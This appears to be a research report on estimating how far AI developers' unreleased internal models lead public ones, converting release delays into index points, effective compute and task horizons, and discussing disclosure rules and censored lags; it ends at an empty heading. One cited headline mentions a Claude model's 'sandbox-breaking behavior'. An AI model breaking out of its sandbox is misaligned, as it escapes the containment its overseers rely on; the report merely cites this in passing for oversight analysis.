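# Estimating the hidden AI capability gap from release delays and growth trends

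## Release lag, capability gap and the basic conversion

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems rarely release a model as soon as they finish training it. They test and adjust it first, and often use it for their own programming and research, so customers sometimes get it months later. On most dates, therefore, the best model inside these companies is stronger than the best public model. Outsiders cannot measure this gap directly because they have no access to the internal model, but they can estimate it from two quantities that are easier to observe, how long companies hold models before release and how fast released models have been improving.

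Developers hold models back to test their safety, reduce the cost of serving them and keep an advantage over rivals. OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Leaked drafts from Anthropic described its new model, Claude Mythos, as very expensive to serve and promised a more efficient version before any general release, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). A model that can do the work of a software engineer or a researcher is also worth more to its owner if rivals cannot buy it. Of the 20 participants in the study of researchers' views who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment.

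Some models have no release date. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. One of them, which the company calls Model 2, appears to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Three months later, Mills (2026) made a stronger claim in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. She reported that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. However, "far more powerful" does not quantify the gap, and nobody outside the companies can check the claim.

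*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025), an essay published by AI Frontiers in August, was an early explanation of why the capability gap matters to outsiders. It notes that GPT-5 had just come out, while another OpenAI model, with gold-medal-level skill in competition mathematics, would stay internal for months. It argues that internal models are the first to acquire skills in cyberattack, bioweapon design and the automation of AI research, and that policymakers are "flying blind" because they cannot track those skills as they emerge. It also suggests that security firms with early access could find and patch weaknesses before attackers get a public model of the same strength. The essay warns that the gap could widen but gives no figure for its size.

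A large capability gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that AI progress will outrun society's ability to understand and react to it, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. The most direct remedy would be disclosure. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report how their internal models differ from their public ones, with benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers should disclose about it. Until developers routinely publish such scores, outsiders have to estimate the gap.

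### The two frontiers

The *internal frontier* is the most capable model that any AI developer has on a given date, released or not. The *public frontier* is the most capable model that the general public can use on that date. The *hidden capability gap* is the difference in capability between the two, measured in a stated unit. Because released models count toward the internal frontier, the gap can be zero but never negative.

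*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models that academic studies evaluate, counts any model that is "publicly or commercially available" towards the public frontier. This report uses a narrower definition, under which a model that only a few selected customers can use is still hidden. Definitions of internal models also vary. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "internal deployment" for systems available only to their developer. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The hidden capability gap depends only on a model's capability and availability, not on the work it does.

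The *release lag* is the time from a stated internal milestone, normally first internal use, to general public release. When a developer has not released a model, as with Model 2, an observer knows only that the lag exceeds the time elapsed so far. Statisticians call such an observation censored, so this is a *censored lag*, even if the developer never releases the model.

The gap between one developer's internal and public models can differ a good deal from the hidden capability gap, which is the gap between the best internal model and the best public model from any developer. Suppose company A has an internal model that scores 110 on some scale and a public model that scores 100, while company B's internal and public models score 106 and 105. A's own gap is 10 points and B's is 1 point. The hidden capability gap is 110 minus 105, or 5 points, because the public can use B's model as well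 as A's. The hidden capability gap cannot exceed the gap at the company with the best internal model, since the best public model is at least as good as that company's public model. Judging from one company's unreleased model therefore tends to overstate how far behind the public is. Judging from a company with a small gap, like B, can understate it, because B's gap gives no information about A's internal model.

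### A gap in time and a gap in capability

People describe the distance between the internal and public frontiers in time or in capability. The gap in time is how long ago the internal frontier reached the public frontier's current level. The gap in capability is the difference between their levels today. On a chart of capability against date, the gap in time is the horizontal distance between the two curves and the gap in capability is the vertical distance.

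Comparing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones provides a worked example in which both capability curves are visible. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that between January and late May 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points on its capability index. It calculated the point gap by subtracting scores day by day, and the lag by searching back to the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the current open one. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher than the older closed model's raised the lag to six months but left the point gap unchanged. Eight points in four months is a pace of 24 points a year, and eight points in six months is a pace of 16, so the stricter matching rule lowers the apparent pace by a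 third.

The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* reports that the best open models perform as well on private benchmarks as the best closed models did 8 to 10 months earlier.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure a gap in months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Using fitted trend lines, scaling01 estimated that the backward-looking gap between Chinese and American models was about six months in July 2026. The same trend lines projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview about eleven months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The forward-looking gap is closer to what someone preparing for a capability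 wants to know, but it is a forecast and so less certain. The conversion described here uses the backward-looking gap.

The length of a release delay does not by itself determine the size of the capability gap. *Frontier Lag* gives an example: Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, yet their capability scores clearly differ. A four-month delay also represents a smaller gap in a year of slow capability growth than in a year of fast growth. This is why the delay is converted into a unit of capability.

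### From months to capability

Let I(t) be the capability of the internal frontier on date t, and P(t) that of the public frontier. The hidden capability gap is I(t) − P(t). Suppose developers release every frontier model, unchanged, exactly L years after its first internal use. Then P(t) = I(t − L), and the gap is I(t) − I(t − L), which is the internal frontier's progress over the previous L years. The release lag then equals the gap in time between the two frontiers. The release lag and the time gap differ if the public gets a weaker version of the model or never gets it at all.

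The rest depends on how capability grows. The *growth rate* is the rise in frontier capability per unit of time. On a scale that rises linearly, by the same number of points each year, the conversion is a multiplication:

gap = growth rate × lag

Other quantities grow exponentially, by the same multiple each year. For these the natural expression of the gap is a ratio, the internal value divided by the public value:

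ratio = (yearly multiple)^(lag in years)

If the source for the growth rate gives a *doubling time* instead, the equivalent formula is:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The lag and the doubling time must be in the same unit. A doubling time of four months means eightfold growth per year, because there are three doublings in a year.

Three units of capability are in common use. *Effective compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model (training compute) multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a developer uses ten times as much calculation and its methods need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Effective compute grows exponentially, and it describes a model's inputs more than its abilities.

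The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks. The statistical method, which comes from educational testing, assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply its scores respond to capability. It then gives each model the capability score that best predicts its results. The scale sets GPT-5 at 150 and has no upper limit, so the linear formula is the usual choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. A point on one version may not equal a point on the other.

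A model's *task horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The evaluation organisation METR, cited by Delaney and Acharya, measured GPT-5's horizon at around two hours for software engineering. The frontier horizon grows exponentially, and its growth rate is usually given as a doubling time.

This invented example compares the three conversions for a lag of four months (a third of a year), using growth rates chosen only to give round answers.

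| Unit | Invented growth rate | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 12 points a year | 12 × 1/3 | 4 points |
| Effective compute | 27 times a year | 27^(1/3) | 3 times |
| Task horizon | doubles every 4 months | 2^(4/4) | 2 times |

If the best public model scores 150 and has a horizon of two hours, the estimate for the best internal model is a score of 154, a horizon of four hours and three times the effective compute. These figures describe the same gap, so it would be a mistake to add them together or to conclude that the gap is larger in compute than in horizon. A more common mistake is to apply the linear formula to an exponential quantity. If effective compute grows 27 times a year, the linear formula gives a four-month gap of nine times, a third of 27, but growth of nine times every four months would compound to 729 times in a year.

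The conversion also works in reverse, from a known capability gap to months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the index and equates this with about a month of progress, which implies growth of roughly 18 points a year. He suspects that the figure is too low. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A model built for internal research may be well ahead at that work but barely ahead on a general index, so a gap needs a stated unit.

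### The assumptions

The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in four assumptions behind it.

- The lag is a known number. In practice developers seldom announce the date of first internal use, and censored lags have no final value to put into the formula.
- The growth rate is steady, so that a rate measured over past years also holds for the last few months. scaling01 counts one clear change in the trend over about five years, with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and perhaps another in late 2025.
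- Capability grows at the same rate inside the companies as outside. Outsiders calculate growth rates from released models, because they have no others. With a constant lag the public curve is a delayed copy of the internal one, so the two rates agree over any period that both curves cover. The part that nobody outside has seen is the most recent lag's worth of internal progress, and that is exactly the part the formula estimates. If internal models have begun to speed up the research that produces their successors, the old rate is too low for it.
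- The best internal model lies on the trend. A growth rate describes an average over many models, and any single model can be above or below the line. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores for Claude Mythos Preview. Model 2, by the company's own account, was a smaller step than that one, and the same four months of lag would have hidden very different amounts of capability in the two cases.

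## How many months pass between internal use and release

Estimating the capability gap from a release delay starts with a number of months, which depends on the two dates used to measure the delay. Developers first pretrain a model on very large amounts of text, then refine it in post-training, and staff often start using intermediate versions while that work continues. Release also happens in stages, from a first announcement to access for everyone. Published lags use different pairs of these dates, so a figure of six months for one model and six weeks for another may not describe the same thing.

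### Start points and end points

The end of pretraining is usually the earliest milestone that outsiders hear about. In late March 2026, for example, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model codenamed Spud had finished pretraining. At this stage researchers can see that a model is unusually capable, but it continues text more readily than it follows instructions, and few people could use it for daily work. Counting from the end of pretraining generally gives the longest lag before release.

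A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of the model saved during training. The first usable checkpoint is the first one that carries out requests well enough to be worth using. Its date would be a good starting point for measuring the delay before release, but only the training team knows that date, and developers seldom publish it.

First internal deployment is the day a developer opens a version to its wider staff. This is the best date for measuring the hidden capability gap, because from then on the company can use an ability that the public lacks. Developers have also published this date, though very rarely.

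At the other end, a developer can announce a model, sometimes with test scores, without giving anyone access. Under restricted access, only chosen customers or partners can use the model. The release lag, as defined earlier, ends at general release, when anyone can use it.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of dates matters. Early signs of the model's strength worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use the model widely. The first early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. By 27 March, drafts of a blog post saying that training had finished had leaked, and Anthropic had confirmed that selected customers were testing the model. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview and opened it to more than 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Logan Graham,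 who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Anthropic instead released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June.

| Start | To announcement and restricted access, 7 April | To general release of Fable 5, 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | Unknown | Unknown |
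| First internal use, 24 February | 42 days | 105 days |
| End of training, 27 March at the latest | At least 11 days | At least 74 days |

The earlier example used an invented growth rate of 12 index points a year. At that rate, a lag of 42 days converts to 1.4 points and a lag of 105 days to 3.5 points, so the choice of end date alone changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5.

The 105 days run from the first use of one model to the release of another. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the launch, describes Fable 5 as an update of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic calls it a configuration of "a new large language model". Under the strict definition, Mythos Preview has no release date and its lag is censored, so the 105 days measure how long the public waited for a model of roughly that class. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after release, following a US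 export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card. The release lag had already ended, but the public frontier fell back when access stopped.

### The dated cases

GPT-4 is the oldest case with a published figure. OpenAI's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) gives a period of six months before release, which OpenAI described as safety work. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, reads this as six months of internal availability. A team testing a model for safety is not the same as a whole company using it, so the figure is an approximate lag from first use. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the end of pretraining about seven months before release. If both figures are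 right, OpenAI started the safety work about a month after pretraining ended.

Buck and Anders also count ten months for o1, the OpenAI model that introduced long chains of reasoning before an answer. They measure from November 2023, when a project known as "Q*" already existed, to o1's release in September 2024. This is the longest lag in the record and one of the least reliable estimates, because the 2023 project may have been a research result far short of the product.

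There is no usable figure for the delay between internal use and release of the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 mathematics olympiad. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, call it a version of GPT-5 and date the result to August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out. That would mean the public had a close relative of the model almost at once. Delaney and Acharya, writing in August 2025, treated it as a separate model that OpenAI would keep internal for months longer. Neither source gives a date of first internal use or a release date for the model itself.

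GPT-6 Astra's release date is fairly clear, but there is no date for when internal use began. OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and promised access "in the coming days" to paying ChatGPT customers and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI mentions in the system card that its monitoring of outside use parallels its "internal setup", which implies internal use but does not date it.

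The newest case is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released to everyone on 9 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model first, so it was usable before release. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an Anthropic engineer having the model build a prototype operating system, which took eight days of continuous work. If he did this before the launch, the lag was at least eight days. It was probably much longer, since outside testing alone takes time.

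| Model | Start | End | Lag | What the dates rest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | General release, March 2023 | About 7 months | Statement by Buck and Anders, without a source |
| GPT-4 | Start of safety work or internal availability, about September 2022 | General release, March 2023 | About 6 months | OpenAI's system card, as cited by Pistillo |
| o1 | Project in existence, November 2023 at the latest | Release, September 2024 | At least 10 months | Buck and Anders; the start is not a date of first use |
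| OpenAI's olympiad model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Accounts disagree on which model it was |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Restricted access, 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | First internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | General release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days | The same card for the start; the end belongs to a later model |
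| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Restricted access, 3 September 2026; wider access days later | Unknown | Axios, for the end only |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown | General release, 9 November 2026 | Unknown, probably over 8 days | Mediasat, for the end and the lower limit |

Only one model in the table has an exact date of first internal use from its developer. The long lags were all at OpenAI between 2022 and 2024, when it had a larger lead over its rivals, and the short one was at Anthropic in 2026. There are too few cases to show whether lags have shortened over time or the two companies behave differently.

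### Why so many start dates are missing

System cards usually confirm that staff used a model before its release but don't say when that use began. Pistillo collects three examples from 2026. Anthropic wrote that it deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training, with growing use, and that it used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before deployment. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a "pre-final version". Unlike these, the card for Mythos Preview gives a date, perhaps because Anthropic was explaining its unusual decision not to release the model and described the steps that led to it.

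Risk reports, in which developers argue that the dangers of their models are under control, can also lag behind internal use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Mythos Preview went into internal use that same month, so the report was almost immediately out of date as a guide to Anthropic's strongest model.

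The most informative disclosure so far came from METR, which spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR listed three recent unreleased models: Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, in August or September, and Model 4, in September or October. It also listed an older one called Unreleased 2022. Staff may have begun using early versions before training ended, as they did with Opus 4.6.

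Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that METR's access included benchmark scores for Anthropic's internal models, but that Anthropic kept the right to redact anything in the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR even had to replace its detailed description of the data with a summary. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. That reasoning applies to details about what drives progress, but the date of a model's first internal use seems unlikely to help a rival much.

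Disclosure laws do not supply the missing information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act has the same quarterly schedule. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that the summaries are confidential, that no independent body verifies them, and that neither law defines which system changes require an update between reports. A quarter is also long compared with recent lags. Mythos Preview reached selected customers six weeks after internal use began, so a model on a similar schedule could enter internal use just after one summary and reach customers before the next was due.

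In the European Union, developers must provide detailed model reports when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, the main document is a general safety framework. According to Pistillo, it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment, largely because the Act exempts systems used only for scientific research and development. In the United States, a federal bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would be enforced only once a developer released a system externally.

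Regular reporting by developers may provide better dates for the start of internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes one report format for California, New York and the EU. It recommends a new report whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If developers published these reports promptly, each one would give outsiders an approximate start date. The proposal reserves some content for regulators, such as signs of insider threats, but a deployment date need not be confidential.

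### Models that never reach the average

An average of completed lags leaves out every model that a company has not yet released. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The average also omits the unreleased Anthropic models. When METR published its report, Model 2 had been complete for three to four months, Model 3 for five weeks to three months, and Model 4 for at most two months. The model from 2022 had remained unreleased for nearly four years.

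Suppose four models enter internal use on the same day. Three are released after two, three and four months, and the fourth is still unreleased after ten. The average lag for the three released models is three months, which understates the average for all four. Counting the fourth model at ten months raises the average to 4.75 months, which is also too low because that model's lag is still growing. The median, by contrast, is 3.5 months no matter how much longer the fourth model remains unreleased.

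Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They often use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which tracks the share of cases still waiting instead of averaging the finished ones. In the example, the share of models still internal falls to 75% after two months, 50% after three and 25% after four, and stays there. The method assumes that models with unfinished lags would have been released at the same pace as others that had waited equally long. Developers break this assumption when they hold back their strongest models because of what those models can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The missing lags are then likely to be longer than the method estimates, and the missing models more capable than the released ones.

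Recent samples are also biased towards short lags because they leave out models that have not yet been released. For example, a list compiled in early November 2026 could include models that entered internal use at the start of September only if they were released within about two months. Such a list would make developers appear to be releasing models faster even if their lags had not changed.

Models that a developer never meant to release need separate treatment because they will have no release date. Public models still catch up with them eventually, and must have overtaken a system from 2022 long ago. The useful interval for an unreleased model therefore ends when any public model matches it, and measures the time gap between the internal and public frontiers. This is also the most sensible way to read the 105 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

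### When the released model is a later version

Measuring from the date of first internal use can also overstate the lag. Developers keep training a model after staff start using it, so the released version is often better than the one staff first used.

Counting the lag from first internal use can overstate the capability gap when a model keeps improving before release. Suppose staff start using a model on 1 January, when it scores 100, and it improves steadily at 12 points a year. On 1 April it scores 103, and the developer freezes that version for final testing and releases it on 1 May. By then the newest internal version scores 104. Counting from first use gives a lag of four months, which converts to a gap of 4 points. The true gap is 1 point, because the developer had reached the released version's score only a month earlier.

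Kwon and Casper expect this drift to be common inside companies. Because an internal system has no customers who need a stable product, its developer can keep fine-tuning it and connecting it to other tools without assigning fixed version numbers. Early and late versions can differ greatly. In an Anthropic demonstration, a team of Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Mediasat reports that an earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days, almost nine times as long.

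The error is limited for Mythos Preview. Anthropic states that the evaluations in its system card generally come from the final snapshot, although some of the incidents the card describes involve earlier ones. If the leaked drafts were right that training had finished by 27 March, the final snapshot was between 11 and 42 days old when Anthropic announced the model, so a lag measured from that snapshot is between a quarter of the first-use lag and all of it. The longer interval of 105 days has the same problem, because Fable 5 must have had its own first day of internal use, on an unknown date, and its release lag may have been much shorter.

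Companies sometimes release less capability than they have internally, so the time from first internal use to release understates the delay. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to keep their largest models for themselves and sell cheaper, distilled models, which are smaller and trained on the larger models' output. Safety restrictions have a similar effect in particular fields. According to Help Net Security, when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Most users therefore still lack the newer model's full capabilities in those fields after its release.

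### Informal estimates

In a forum discussion after the release of GPT-5, one participant wrote that he usually assumed internal models were about six months ahead of released ones, and asked whether anyone was collecting the rumours that could test this. But he questioned why OpenAI's developers would find a rival's public coding tool useful if OpenAI had models six months ahead. Another participant replied that internal models were not six months ahead in general but could be several months ahead on particular tests. He gave the example of the olympiad model, which he thought OpenAI probably did not use much for ordinary work. Six months is close to the GPT-4 figure, but nothing dated from 2026 supports it.

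In an earlier forum exchange, from around the start of 2025, one participant doubted that companies were keeping models internal for longer, and thought the trend had been flat or towards shorter periods. His main evidence was a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions of that model, seven and three months before the remark, and Amodei did not specify which he meant. The delay would be two to five months for the older version and six to nine for the newer. Whether it was shorter than GPT-4's seven months depends on which version he meant, and on whether "trained" referred to pretraining or the whole process. The argument is a reasonable challenge to the claim that delays were growing, but it cannot establish that they were shrinking.

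Buck and Anders approach the question by considering what employees know. They guess that working inside a leading AI company is as useful as owning a crystal ball that shows the world 2.5 months ahead. The guess is based on Buck's judgement as a well-connected outside researcher and is close to the median answer from the company staff he asked. He would like to see a proper survey.

The 2.5 months cover everything useful for AI safety, including how companies train their models to behave and how much their leaders can be trusted, so they are not an estimate of the release lag. Buck and Anders rank knowledge of model capabilities below these other topics. The comparison also assumes an outsider who already hears a good deal of gossip, and an employee who learns little about rival companies. On capabilities alone, Buck and Anders think competition now pushes companies to deploy soon after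 training and testing, so staff learn about new models not much earlier than everyone else. They add that even for Mythos Preview, outsiders had evaluation results one month after internal deployment. The documented interval was six weeks, however, and seeing test results is a weaker form of access than using the model.

The informal figures are therefore useful mainly as a check on the dated ones. For released models, the best evidence from 2026 is the three and a half months between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. A four-month lag is slightly longer than that and much shorter than the lags for GPT-4 and o1, so it is plausible for released models. But no observed lag gives an upper limit for a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

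## Converting months into effective compute

Effective compute grows with both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much developers get out of the same compute, so converting a release lag into effective compute requires a growth rate for each. Outsiders have a fairly good estimate of the growth rate for training compute but a poor one for efficiency.

### Why the two rates multiply

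The two rates multiply because better methods get more out of every unit of compute, including the units a developer adds. If new methods need a third of the compute for the same performance, and the developer also makes its training run five times larger, the old methods would need 15 times the original compute to match the result.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. They also observed that such efficiency gains multiply with gains in hardware.

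With both rates expressed as yearly multiples, the conversion is:

ratio = (growth in training compute × growth in efficiency)^(lag in years)

Researchers often express the ratio in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the two growth rates add on that scale. Fivefold growth a year is 0.70 orders of magnitude and threefold growth is 0.48, for a total of 1.18. A four-month lag corresponds to a third of that, or about 0.39 orders of magnitude.

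### Growth in training compute

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. For a standard language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. If a developer keeps those numbers secret, analysts can instead estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run.

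According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six times). The rate depends little on how one defines the frontier. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, found growth of four to five times a year whether it measured all notable models, frontier models, the top language models or the top models within leading companies.

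This pace may not last. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so to keep it up, training runs must take a rising share of the chips or last longer. Runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. But spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists compute spending as growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A dollar also buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so these rates would correspond to roughly 6 and 4.5 times as much compute each year. That is in line with the fivefold trend, although a company's total spending covers far more than its largest training run.

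### Growth in algorithmic efficiency

The usual historical figure of about threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a known relationship between a model's size, its training data and its prediction error, or loss:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. The paper represents better methods by letting the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the calendar year, even for a model whose actual size stays the same. It fits the growth rates to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year (1.8 to 6.3).

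This estimate covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models arrived. It also assumes that every developer has equally good methods on any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers who made the estimate concedes that this assumption is clearly false and that correcting it could change the rate a great deal. He also gives a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data.

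Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method and got about sixfold a year. They scored models on a single capability scale, the forerunner of the ECI, and related the score to training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

The slope k is the capability a developer gains from more compute with unchanged methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, the researchers compared small and large models within three generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight family, because each generation used one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the frontier models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential of the result gives 5.9, which means that the same capability needs about six times less compute each year.

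The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The second Llama generation implies that efficiency grows 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20 times. Including statistical error widens the range to 1 to 50 times. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to the older figure: the halving time of eight months, a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of four times a year, and threefold growth calculated from the falling price of using open models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the agreement between training and usage data as a reason to pool them. That agreement is a weaker reason to pool them when estimating effective compute, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.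 The Epoch AI newsletter puts the current rate at around ten times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Sixfold is a reasonable central value, but the evidence does not rule out threefold or tenfold.

### Why catch-up estimates are higher

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, reports that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The author, Aaron Scher, took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, he tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach it and fitted a line through the record-setting models. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average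 using weights he chose was about 60-fold.

These figures measure how quickly followers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Unlike the leader, followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the output of a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not let a developer's largest training run reach a higher level.

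The average is also fragile. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the rates for individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic in the discussion argued that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. His own overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and he warns that catch-up differs from progress at the frontier.

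*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a single range for efficiency growth, 3 to 60 times a year, that includes both kinds of estimate. Combining them suits a paper about how long governments can restrict dangerous models by limiting compute, because followers are part of that problem. But using 60 in the formula here would give a four-month ratio of 6.7, more than twice the ratio for sixfold efficiency growth.

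### The four-month example

If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. Over a four-month lag, it grows by a factor of 15^(1/3), or about 2.5. If efficiency instead grows 6x a year, effective compute grows 30x a year, and the four-month factor is about 3.1.

| Efficiency growth per year | Basis | Effective compute growth per year | Four-month ratio | Orders of magnitude |
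|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time (no gain) | Low end, Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 5 times | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 15 times | 2.5 | 0.39 |
| 6 times | Central estimate, Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 30 times | 3.1 | 0.49 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI newsletter | 50 times | 3.7 | 0.57 |
| 50 times | High end, Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 250 times | 6.3 | 0.80 |

The ratio varies much less than the yearly efficiency rate because the lag is only a third of a year. A 50-fold range in the efficiency rate produces less than a fourfold range in the ratio. Growth in training compute matters even less. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, raising compute growth from 4 to 6 times a year changes the ratio only from 2.9 to 3.3.

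The length of the lag has a larger effect. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, the 42 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its restricted release give a ratio of 1.5, and the 105 days between that first use and the release of Fable 5 give 2.7.

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold, or two orders of magnitude, with each whole-number generation of GPT. A four-month gap is 0.39 to 0.49 orders of magnitude, less than a quarter of that step.

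### Training compute rises in steps

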